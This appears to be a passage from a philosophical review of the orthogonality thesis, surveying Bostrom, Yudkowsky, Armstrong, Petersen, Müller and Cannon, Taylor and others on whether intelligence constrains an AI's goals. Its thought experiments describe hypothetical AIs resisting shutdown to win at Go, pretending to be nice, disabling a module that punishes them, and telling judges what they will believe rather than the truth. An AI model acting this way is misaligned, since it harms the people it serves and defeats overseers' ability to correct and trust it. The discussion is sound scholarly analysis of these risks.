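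Some evidence supports the claim that high intelligence rules out foolish goals, but all of it comes from humans, and even in humans intelligence and motives are only loosely connected. A skilled con artist may understand his victims' hopes and fears better than their families do, and he uses that understanding to take their savings.

### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

The best-known version of this reply is Rob Bensinger's "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" (2013). He imagines asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ending up in a heap of ashes. A superintelligence would not be too stupid to understand him or too weak to do as he asked, and nobody built this one to hate him. The remaining explanation is that it understood him perfectly well but did not have the goal of doing what he meant.

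Bensinger adds that programmers have to specify the goals of an early "seed" AI before it understands much. They can't leave the job to the highly intelligent system it will later become, because that system will judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. Telling the seed to become friendly once it is clever enough to understand friendliness doesn't avoid the problem, because it needs some way of recognising friendliness, and the programmers may specify that badly too.

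Learning where a desire came from doesn't necessarily change it. People who learn that sexual desire evolved because it led to children rarely stop using contraceptives as a result. The comparison with AI is inexact, because evolution, unlike an AI's designers, had no intentions that people could ignore.

Whether Loosemore or Bensinger is right about a particular AI nanny depends on its goal. If the goal is to give people what its makers meant by happiness, and the nanny concludes that they meant a dopamine drip, it has made a factual mistake that a superintelligence would not make. If the goal is instead a high level of dopamine in human brains, the drip achieves it, and the nanny has all its facts right, including the fact that its makers are horrified. Better information wouldn't automatically remove this goal, because a goal, however strange, isn't a false belief.

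Hibbard, Loosemore and Pinker therefore need a further premise, either that the builders have made the AI want to do what they meant, or that understanding what they meant will make it want to. Yudkowsky and Bensinger need two premises, that building an AI can leave it with some other goal and that the AI will keep that goal as it learns more. The tank story and the counting argument make the first premise plausible, but they don't show how often it happens. Dung explains in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that to refute the second, an opponent has to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a mind's final goals. Several philosophers have tried to show this.

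### Goals that have to fit together

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) starts from Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This goal doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper. It also doesn't settle whether an ordinary clip still counts if nobody can ever use it because the AI is turning all the paper and people into clips. Nobody could program the answers to all such questions in advance, so the AI has to learn what its goal is.

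That creates a puzzle Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. Learning requires a standard of correctness. If the AI changes its goal because the goal falls short of some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. If there is no standard, the change is arbitrary and the AI has learned nothing.

Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard, because it can guide the AI's reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal. For example, a goal that both demands and forbids clips under 20 nanometres has to change. An AI that wants clips made of a certain material has to give up that goal when it learns that the material doesn't exist. In these cases, the AI's beliefs do reshape its goals.

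Petersen argues from coherence to ethics by considering how an agent treats its future selves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, though on Tuesdays he minds pain as much as anyone. Sharon Street worked out how such a person, whom she calls Hortense, would have to live. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she needs something like a gang of thugs to drag her there. Petersen takes this to show that a coherent agent must cooperate with its future selves.

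Software can copy itself, so for an AI there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant with the same goals. Petersen applies the same reasoning to the AI's origins. The AI is itself a descendant of its designers' plans, and the designers' goals are connected with other people's. Since the AI is still working out its own goal, it has to make sense of all these people's goals. It will see why people want paperclips and make useful ones. Petersen thinks reasoning that tries to reconcile everyone's goals is close to being ethics.

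Allan Gibbard's coherent Caligula is an old objection to deriving ethics from coherence. This Caligula wants as much suffering in the world as possible and plans for it without contradicting himself. Petersen accepts that consistency alone would not stop him, so he adds the claims about copies and descendants. But the step from descendants back to predecessors is doubtful. An AI has a reason to pass its goals on, because successors who share them will help to achieve them. It has no such reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. If it wants tiny useless paperclips, the fact that its designers wanted useful ones gives it no reason to change its goal.

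Petersen could fairly answer that an AI which is still learning its goal doesn't yet want tiny useless clips. But "make useful clips and leave people alone" and "make tiny clips out of everything" are both coherent policies, so coherence alone won't determine which one the AI arrives at. That will also depend on the half-formed goals it starts with and how much weight it gives each of them.

Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical at about 30%. He finds every step of the argument plausible, but the argument needs all of them, and six independent steps that were each 82% likely would all hold only about 30% of the time. He also concedes that the argument fails for goals simple enough to specify completely. If a company could define a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size, and maximising the number of such objects were enough to drive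 a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". Four years later, in *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) lists the puzzle about learning final values first among three philosophical problems for anyone who wants AIs to learn our values.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that the usual argument for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two different senses. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon 2021) reconstructs the argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In the first premise, they say, "intelligence" means general intelligence like ours, only greater. In the second, it means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good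 means to a given end. They accept each premise in its own sense, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the two senses differ.

They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general must keep judging which battles matter and may decide to lose one to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier because it considers only the board. To become a threat, it would have to look beyond the game and recognize that it can't win if someone turns it off. But they argue that a machine able to do that should also be able to consider whether winning is worthwhile.

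Müller and Cannon's best example is a vastly improved Go program they call AlphaGo+++. For the catastrophe story to hold, the program must have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but apparently must not have thoughts such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They think this division is arbitrary.

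Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, agrees that their reconstruction captures an important part of how many researchers think about the risk, but he defends the argument (Häggström 2021). One good answer is that the program could have every thought on the list. It could understand that some things matter more to humans than Go, and that world domination would make people suffer. The thought about the off switch affects what the program does because the switch affects whether it wins, while the thought about suffering affects what it does only if suffering affects the game or the program already cares about it. The line isn't arbitrary, because it separates thoughts that bear on the program's goal from thoughts that don't, and the program can understand both kinds. In both premises, "intelligence" can then mean skill at understanding the world and getting results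 in it.

Müller and Cannon are right that people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, often when goals conflict and they have to decide which is more important. A man who gives up a lucrative job because he never sees his children already cared about them. This kind of reflection requires something else the mind already cares about to weigh against the old goal, and a machine that cares only about Go would have nothing else. A machine with many goals might revise some of them, but how it revised them would depend on the others.

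Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the catastrophe argument. Its defenders could say that no goal is better than another, so an AI couldn't discover a better one by reflecting. Or they could say that an AI might see that its goal is wrong and have no motivation to change it. Müller and Cannon reply that either claim would need its own defence. The second does need one, because philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can sincerely judge an act wrong and be completely unmoved. But the Go program doesn't have to judge its goal wrong at all, because it can know exactly what humans call wrong, and predict their moral judgements better than they can, without making any moral judgements itself.

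### Feeling what others feel

David Pearce, a philosopher who campaigns for the abolition of suffering, would say that such a program doesn't really understand people. In "The Biointelligence Explosion" (2012) he reserves the name *full-spectrum superintelligence* for a mind that understands what experiences are like for those who have them, as well as physics and strategy. To understand someone's agony in this sense, a mind has to feel something like that agony. Pearce compares this with mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else being touched. Agony includes an urgent wish for it to stop, so a mind that felt everyone's pain as vividly as its own would be as unwilling to torture a stranger as to torture itself.

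If Pearce is right, nobody could build the engineer that knows what drowning is like and still wants only to put steel into bridges. But an engineer could know a great deal about drowning without knowing what it is like, just as a cardiologist can explain and predict heart attacks without having had one. A machine with this kind of knowledge about people could predict when they would panic, whom they would trust and what they would give up to avoid pain. Pearce could reply that it would still be missing something real, and he may be right. That ignorance would not obviously stop it from outmanoeuvring everyone, though. If it didn't, his argument would show only that the machine shouldn't be called "full-spectrum".

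Feeling other people's pain doesn't guarantee kindness either. Someone who can't bear a report about a famine may send money or may turn off the television. A mind that could edit itself could stop feeling that pain even more easily.

### Concepts that arrive early

Most of these arguments predate modern language models, and Hibbard and Yudkowsky both imagined an AI that acquires its goals while it still understands very little. Hibbard's 2001 plan starts with a crude smile recogniser and builds the superintelligence around it. Bensinger's point about the seed AI also assumes that the goals come before the understanding.

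Companies now train a language model on human writing before they train it to behave as they want. In a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that such a model has to grasp concepts like helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early. He contrasts this with natural selection, which could not have made people want to maximise their genetic fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. Carlsmith accepts that an AI can know what honesty is without caring about it, but he thinks early understanding makes it more likely that human concepts will shape what the AI wants.

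This weakens Bensinger's point about timing. The makers no longer have to define honesty for a system that understands nothing, because the concept is already there for further training to reinforce. It also makes molecular smileys a less likely outcome. Carlsmith observes that when current models misbehave, they mostly seem to pursue aims people can recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful. But he thinks it quite plausible that fully understanding these systems would reveal motives that are strange by human standards.

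The problem of the 64 rules remains in a milder form. Suppose people reward a model for answers they judge to be honest. "Say what is true" and "say what the judges will believe" both fit those rewards, as long as the judges never catch a lie or reject a truth. A model trained on human writing understands both rules before the rewards begin, so its early grasp of honesty helps only if the training favours the first rule.

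## The view that almost any mind design is possible

Yudkowsky's replies to Hibbard come from a broader view that a mind could have almost any combination of abilities, beliefs and goals. People who hold this view can agree that human minds are integrated, but they deny that we can learn much about minds in general from humans.

### The map and the counting argument

In his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky described a map of possible minds. All humans fit into one tiny dot, because members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ much. The dot lies inside an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than humans but are still people in some sense. Around the ellipse is a larger region of posthuman minds, which includes everything transhumans might grow into. The rest of the map holds minds in general, including AIs too odd to count as posthuman.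 The map lies within a still larger space of optimization processes, which includes natural selection, a process that can design complicated things without being a mind.

The map has no scale and proves nothing. Yudkowsky uses it to discourage people from predicting what an AI will do by imagining themselves in its place. He thinks two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia do. People and petunias share ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine. It has barely changed in two billion years because so many other genes depend on it that mutations tend to break something. AIs need not share any such inheritance. But the example also suggests how integration could limit designs, since a part that everything else depends on is hard to change by itself.

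He argues for the map's size by counting designs. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* supposes that a designer has at least a billion yes-or-no choices. That gives at least 2^1,000,000,000 designs, a number with about 301 million digits. Each design could be a counterexample to a claim that every mind has some property P, or an example that proves a claim that at least one mind has P. For instance, a single exception would refute the claim that every generally intelligent mind understands people.

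But some claims about minds have no exceptions, however many possible minds there are. Consider minds whose entire memory is a billion bits. Each can be in 2^1,000,000,000 different states, but there are 2^2,000,000,000 possible strings of two billion bits. Some of these strings must therefore leave the mind in the same state, and it can't tell afterwards which of them it saw. So no such mind can reliably memorise every two-billion-bit string it is shown. This limit follows from the size of the memory, so it applies to every design.

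Yudkowsky claims in his essay only that, for almost any "logically consistent" property, some possible mind has it. He later called the counting argument exceptionally generic, since it works equally well for any property. It is a good answer to someone who thinks minds must be integrated only because human minds are, but it doesn't answer an argument that a mind without integration would need more memory than it could have. Yudkowsky also complains about people who defend a claim about all minds by refusing to call any strange design a mind.

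### Bostrom's thesis and the paid paperclip maker

The orthogonality thesis applies this view to goals. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) begins its statement of the thesis this way: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly what Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence. An AI could use it to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

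The thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom points out that it could still be true if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate anyone who holds them. An AI might have stronger desires that override that motivation, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Its design might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Bostrom adds that a superintelligent agent need not be fully rational in every domain, so his view also allows for minds that reason much better in some domains than in others.

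In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. According to the weak form, if a goal is feasible to pursue, some possible agent pursues it. According to the strong form, this agent also need not be twisted, inefficient or defective, because pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, has argued against the strong form on the ground that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs and values.

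Yudkowsky argues for the strong form by imagining aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. Someone who cares only about the money would look for the plan with the highest expected payment, while an AI whose only goal is paperclips would look for the plan expected to make the most paperclips. The expected payment is always a million dollars times the expected number of paperclips, so the same plan ranks first for both. They therefore have the same problem to solve and can use the same reasoning.

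A lack of curiosity need not handicap the AI, because it would still have a reason to study electromagnetism as well as paperclips. A person working for the aliens would see that electromagnetism helps with running factories, and an AI that reasons equally well would see it too. It would also see that negotiating and pretending to be nice are useful.

The argument compares minds that are already intelligent, but wanting paperclips might make a difference earlier, while a mind is learning to reason, or later, when it rewrites itself. The people in the story learned to reason over years in which they cared about parents, friends and games, so Yudkowsky's comparison can't show that a mind could have learned as much while caring only about paperclips. The AI also has to keep its goal as it rewrites itself, whereas a paid worker only has to keep wanting money. Yudkowsky accepts that any special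 difficulty in keeping the goal would count against his thesis, but like Bensinger he expects a mind to judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the murders.

According to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks there is a significant chance that only some goals can survive this process in powerful AIs with limited resources. For instance, a system that keeps retraining its own parts might be able to check them only against its sense data, so only goals about sense data would last. That would be bad because kindness might not survive.

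### Armstrong's machines

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), says the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a narrower one, that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal that isn't hopelessly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

He starts with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited resources. It considers every computable explanation of its observations and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but its designer can tie the reward to any goal whose progress can be measured. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* objects that AIXI can do arbitrarily well or badly depending on which abstract computer it is defined on. That undermines the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent for every environment. It doesn't obviously show that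 intelligence is tied to particular goals, because the designer could keep the same abstract computer and change only the reward.

Armstrong next imagines asking an AIXI-like agent to design an ordinary AI that pursues its goal in the real world. If the agent can succeed, such an AI can exist. But an opponent would dispute the assumption that a capable AI with that goal is possible. If every feasible AI with that goal were mediocre, even an unlimited designer could only find a mediocre one.

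Armstrong's better argument is that a powerful being could make a rich human society pursue a strange goal, such as turning a desert into paperclips, by threatening to destroy it otherwise. To deny the thesis for that goal, he says, one would have to claim that the society couldn't do it, and history gives little reason to think so. The people would still want to survive rather than to make paperclips. Armstrong counts the society as the agent, and whether that is fair depends on whether one cares about what the society does or what its members want.

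Armstrong puts the same arrangement inside one machine. One part of the AI is as intelligent as a human and wants to survive. A much simpler part measures progress towards a goal and punishes or erases the intelligent part when progress is too slow. Armstrong proposes this for human-level AIs. The argument looks weaker for more intelligent AIs, because the intelligent part might find a way to disable the simple one.

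For superintelligent AIs, he relies mainly on an *oracle*, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. Builders could connect an oracle to a human-level AI with any goal they liked. The human-level AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the one that best served its goal. Together they would be a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who rejects the thesis therefore has to say that nobody could build such an oracle or connect it to an AI with the wrong goal. This is a strong argument against the idea that understanding always brings good aims, because the oracle supplies the understanding and the human-level AI supplies the goal.

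Armstrong distinguishes two views an opponent might hold. *Convergence* is the view that all superintelligences built by humans would end up with one of a few goals. *Incompleteness* is the weaker view that there are large categories of goals no such superintelligence could have. Convergence would have to hold even if the designers knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. Armstrong admits that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness, though incompleteness alone would contradict the thesis.

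### What the defenders concede

The thesis covers "more or less any" goal, not every goal, because its defenders accept exceptions. An agent that urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, as Bostrom notes, and a very simple system can't hold a very complicated goal. Armstrong excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or that an agent would need twenty years to consult. Yudkowsky excludes goals that nobody could make progress on even for pay, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. He also excludes goals about reasons, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

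Armstrong and Yudkowsky disagree about impossible goals. Armstrong thinks an AI can have such a goal, like disproving a basic rule of logic, and would start looking for a contradiction in logic. The disagreement is small, because Armstrong is asking whether an agent can have the goal, while Yudkowsky is asking how well it can pursue it.

One of Bostrom's exceptions matters more for integration. He says that for an agent to have a goal, the goal may need to be functionally integrated with the agent's decision-making processes. A description of paperclips sitting unused in memory isn't a goal. So even the best-known defence of nearly unlimited variety in minds seems to require some integration between a mind's goals and the part of it that plans.

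A mind design can be possible but unlikely. Suppose that a certain goal requires a million of the billion design choices to go one particular way and leaves the rest free. Then 2^999,000,000 designs have that goal, but they make up only one in every 2^1,000,000 designs. Neither figure is the probability that a company will build such an AI, since companies don't pick designs at random. Armstrong expects real designers to aim at a narrow part of the space of goals, and sees the thesis mainly as a warning to them that intelligence alone won't give an AI good goals. Bostrom thinks some goals are easier to build than others, since he expects an AI that counts sand to be simpler to make than one with human values. These arguments don't support reading "orthogonal" as "unrelated in practice".

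The thesis also doesn't show that the engineer that thinks copper doesn't conduct is possible. A successful paperclip maximiser would have to combine knowledge of metallurgy, economics and human psychology in a single plan, so it would be extremely well integrated. A mind that performs well without any integration would have to be a much stranger machine.

### A conversation stored in advance

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine designed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A huge team of programmers writes down every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might decide to answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations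 that begin with it, picks one, and types the next sentence from that conversation. When the judge answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

The machine would do well on any subject, but it has no integration. Conversations about chess and soup are separate entries, and nothing in one affects the other. The programmers could easily give it a false belief about copper by changing only the conversations that mention copper wire. A judge could notice the inconsistency only by bringing up both copper wire and copper in some other context within the hour.

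Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of everything clever in it. He takes intelligence to mean having thought or reason, which behaviour alone can't guarantee. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply by Hanoch Ben-Yami, argues that the machine's use of language is enough to show that it isn't intelligent, without looking inside it. But Block's machine does well across many domains, at least in conversation and for an hour, so anyone who says it lacks general intelligence because it connects nothing has made integration part of the definition.

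The problem with the machine is its size. A short conversation of 1,000 characters, using 26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks, could be any of 30^1,000 strings, or about 10^1,477. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, there would be enough atoms only for conversations of up to 54 characters. The question "Could you tell me how to get to the station from here?" is already that long, which leaves no room for an answer.

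Most of these strings are gibberish. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that English carries very roughly one bit of information per letter, which would leave about 2^1,000, or 10^301, strings that read like English. Block also suggests storing the conversations as a tree, with only one reply for each thing the judge might type. If the judge types half the characters, this cuts the number from 10^301 to about 10^150, still 10^70 times too many.

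Block knew this and himself put the number of conversations for an hour at 10^1,500. He replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. He also said that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, which would leave room for the machine. The table is therefore logically possible, as is Yampolskiy's mind with infinite computing resources, but as far as anyone knows, it is physically impossible in this universe.

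### Why reuse is cheaper

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, uses an example to show how a machine smaller than Block's could hold the same conversation. Early on, the judge types that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. Block's machine needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given, such as Fred or Michio, and each branch contains its own copy of everything that might follow. An ordinary program stores the name and looks it up when the judge asks, so it needs only one branch for all the names.

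The saving grows quickly with the number of facts. If the judge might mention ten such facts, each with a thousand possible values, Block's machine needs 1,000^10, or 10^30, versions of the rest of the conversation. A program can store the ten facts in 100 bits, because ten bits are enough to pick out one of a thousand values. This is integration on a small scale, since a fact stored at one point is available at every later point.

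Block thought that tricks might shrink his machine without making it smarter. McDermott answers that "one man's tricks are another man's trade", meaning that someone who adds enough tricks is just writing an intelligent program. He also doubts that the full table would be as stupid as Block says. An automatic process could in principle produce it by converting a program that models a human mind, much as software engineers store answers in advance to save time. Either way, the programmers or the original program would have had to connect the facts while working out the table's replies, so all the thinking would still have to be done.

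Block imagines a computer that avoids the explosion in another way. It copies a person's behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in her body, so it solves the same equations again and again instead of storing a list of conversations. He thinks it wouldn't be intelligent. But its answers would be good only because the person it simulates has an integrated mind, so it doesn't show that a system can perform well without integration.

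With limited resources, a mind is therefore feasible only if it reuses knowledge, but this doesn't establish how widely it must do so. *Orthogonality is expensive*, which summarises an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, puts full generality at one end of a trade-off curve. Specialised systems can need fewer resources because they exploit patterns that recur in their own domains. Whether the future brings one fully general AI, several fairly general ones or a great many specialists then depends on how steeply resource needs rise with generality.

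### General ability without one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, favors specialized AI systems. He proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which each service has a limited task, such as translating documents, designing circuits, or checking those designs. When people need something no service can do, they use other services to develop a new one. Together, the services could in time do everything a superintelligent agent could do. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that the C of "Comprehensive" serves the same purpose as the G in AGI, or artificial general intelligence.

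Unlike Block's table, Drexler's system of services could plausibly be built, and it resembles how companies already make software. A translator works better if it knows a great deal about the world, and Drexler argues that it can have this knowledge and still do nothing but translate. The services could also make an agent with goals of its own, as one product among many.

If Drexler is right, general ability doesn't require a single integrated mind. His view doesn't settle whether a single mind with general ability must be integrated, because he presents his collection of services as quite unlike a mind. The collection may also be more integrated than it looks. If a development service uses something a contract-reading service learned to improve a translation service, knowledge has moved from one domain to another, though more slowly than in a brain.

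Something must also decide which services to combine. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed sideways. As it began to move, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it sway more. A service for structures could have requested data on people's weight from a service for crowds and received a perfect answer. But requesting data on how people walk on a moving floor would have required recognizing that this might matter, which takes some knowledge of both subjects.

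Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) makes this objection. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, says that while writing about Drexler's ideas he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on much of his other knowledge. He can't see how separate services for understanding ideas and writing essays would divide that work. He accepts that a general AI could have modules, but doubts that people can specify what each module does and how the modules connect as well as training can. And since humans use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks, he expects building those abilities once to be more efficient than building them into every service.

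Ngo thinks that a service able to combine the others for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world, and might then resemble the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. He guesses that Drexler would build this service out of smaller ones too. They would then disagree about whether such a collection could compete with a unified system. Since 2019 the market has largely favoured unified systems, as a single language model now translates, writes programs and summarises contracts. But companies also connect these models to search engines, calculators and other programs, because a calculator still multiplies large numbers with less computation than a language model does.

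## The view that goals and intelligence are partly linked

Jessica Taylor's objection to the strong orthogonality thesis is part of a wider position, which she set out in 2024 as the *Obliqueness Thesis*. She thinks that becoming more intelligent tends to change a mind's goals, but that different minds need not end up with the same ones. She therefore rejects the strong orthogonality thesis, on which a mind could become more intelligent without any pressure on its goals. She also rejects the opposite view, which she calls *diagonal* and associates with the philosopher Nick Land, that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

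She also denies that minds split neatly into a belief part, which converges as the mind learns, and a value part, which learning doesn't change. Most of her arguments are about this claim, the more unusual half of her thesis.

### The length of a program

Taylor reads the strong thesis as a claim about the shortest program that would produce a given agent:

length of agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

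The constant covers whatever code joins the two. Length matters because each extra bit in a program halves the chance that a process choosing bits at random will produce it. If the formula holds, an unlikely goal is just as unlikely in a highly intelligent agent as in an unintelligent one.

Taylor expects the formula to fail because a goal can reuse parts of the mind that holds it, and some goals can reuse more of a given mind than others. Suppose an AI's intelligence takes 1,000,000 bits to write down and its goal takes 10,000, but 6,000 of those 10,000 describe concepts the AI already uses to think. The whole program then needs 1,004,000 bits instead of 1,010,000, and the random process is 2^6,000 times as likely to produce it as the formula implies.

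That seems right, but foolish goals can also reuse concepts the AI already has. An AI that understands offices already has the concept of a paperclip, so a goal about paperclips needs little more than a pointer to that concept. The same is true of kindness. A goal adds relatively more complexity when it is built from concepts that the AI would otherwise have no use for.

### Trading beliefs against values

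Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. For example, Ruth and Omar are each deciding whether to take an umbrella. To find the expected utility of a choice, they multiply its utility in each kind of weather by the probability of that weather, then add the results.

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Ruth takes the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
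| Ruth leaves it | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Omar's probabilities | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Omar takes the umbrella | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Omar leaves it | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |

Omar gives rain twice the weight that Ruth does, so his odds of rain are 2 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. His utilities in the rain are half of hers, which cancels the doubling. Dividing by 1.5 to turn his weights back into probabilities shrinks both of his totals by the same factor, so he and Ruth both take the umbrella.

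The trick works for any number of worlds. If we multiply the probability of each world w by some positive number k(w), divide the utilities in that world by the same k(w), and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, every action keeps its rank.

Omar's utility is odd, though, because it depends on the world as well as the outcome. If he takes the umbrella, the outcome is the same in either weather: he stays dry and has an umbrella to carry. Ruth values that outcome at 6 whatever the weather, but Omar values it at 3 in the rain and 6 otherwise. Taylor writes the altered utility as a function of the outcome alone, which works only if the description of the outcome includes the weather. The statistician Leonard Savage derived a single set of probabilities from an agent's choices by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every world, but we can't confirm that assumption from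 the choices themselves.

So the result proves that even a perfectly consistent agent's choices aren't enough to identify its beliefs and values. Taylor goes further. Nobody thinks beliefs are independent of intelligence, so she argues that if beliefs and values are interchangeable, values probably aren't independent of it either.

This doesn't follow, because two descriptions can fit the same choices even though only one fits the mind that made them. Suppose Ruth and Omar look up the records and learn that it rains on exactly half of such mornings. Ruth changes nothing. If Omar accepts the figure and keeps his utilities, taking the umbrella is now worth 4.5 to him and leaving it is worth 5, so he leaves it at home. They had always chosen alike, and now they differ because Omar corrected a false belief. Trading probabilities against utilities is therefore harmless only for beliefs that no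 evidence could test. As long as evidence changes beliefs but not values, the distinction between the two is real. Taylor doubts that minds in general work this way, but she needs her other arguments to show it.

Abram Demski's *probability is real and value is complex* shows how probabilities and utilities can change together while the preference between two options stays the same. A traveller must go left or right, and is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In the first, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the second, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). Going left is better on average. Demski plots each possibility as a point, with its probability on one axis and its probability times its utility on the other, and rotates all the points by 30 degrees. Going left is still better.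 But the new probabilities give the traveller about a 25% chance of being in the first world if she goes left and about a 69% chance if she goes right, as though her choice of path were evidence about which world she was in.

Demski calls this a counterintuitive fact, and some readers suspected it was only a mathematical trick. The rotated probabilities fit the traveller's choice, but they would be very strange things to believe, which is at least a reason to prefer some ways of dividing belief from value over others.

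The ambiguity gets worse when an agent makes systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. They prove that any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable planner. A woman who eats cake every day may like cake and be good at getting what she likes, or she may loathe cake and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the wants and the planner makes the description hardly any longer. One of the simplest explanations is that she wants nothing and only has fixed habits.

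Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires assumptions about which wants and mistakes are reasonable. This is true even if the observer knows what the woman would do in every situation. But their result is about what can be inferred from behaviour, and their model assumes from the start that she has a reward function, so it is not evidence that she lacks a real preference about cake.

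Yudkowsky makes the same substitution in his story about aliens who pay for paperclips. He gives readers an unusual belief about money instead of asking them to imagine wanting paperclips for their own sake. Taylor accepts the story, but she points out that more intelligent people would change their minds about which aliens were likely to pay and what the aliens would count as a paperclip, and would then behave differently. They would still want the money, so this is not an example of intelligence changing a final goal.

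### Minds that cannot calculate everything

Taylor puts more weight on the limits of real minds. An ideal agent would have one consistent set of utilities and probabilities for everything that might happen. No physical agent could score every possible state of the world, because there are far too many, as with the lines of Cherniak's truth tables. Simple minds get by with habits and rough preferences that often conflict. More intelligent minds can find and remove more of these conflicts, and they have a reason to do so, which is to avoid money pumps. Taylor concludes that it is awkward to combine low intelligence with perfectly consistent values, or high intelligence with very inconsistent ones. She thinks this refutes the strong thesis and casts some doubt even on the weak one, since serious conflicts between an agent's values may limit how intelligent it can become.

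The obvious reply is that an AI that wants only paperclips is just as consistent as one that wants only staples. Making a set of values consistent limits their form but leaves their content almost entirely open. Gustafsson's candidate, who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, could break the cycle by reversing any one of those preferences. Her favourite would be B if she reversed the first, C if she reversed the second, and A if she reversed the third. Someone who knew only that she would become consistent couldn't predict which contract she would want most.

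The example fits Taylor's position fairly well, because greater consistency changes the candidate's preferences without determining what they become. It counts much less against the weak thesis, which requires only that at least one agent be possible for each feasible goal. Somebody could hold any of the three consistent rankings.

Low intelligence limits goals more directly. Taylor observes that an animal that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. But Bostrom had already conceded that very simple systems can't have very complicated goals, and the argument with him is mainly about highly intelligent minds.

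### A market in mathematical claims

Ordinary probability theory poorly describes how beliefs change through thought alone, because it requires a reasoner to be as sure of every theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2. But mathematicians are unsure of things that follow from what they know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm for handling this kind of uncertainty. Taylor, one of the paper's five authors, uses the algorithm as her main model of how a limited mind develops.

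The algorithm works like a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, and the share's price is the algorithm's probability for the statement. The traders are computer programs, and more of them join over time. A slow theorem prover gradually proves or disproves more statements. The algorithm sets prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

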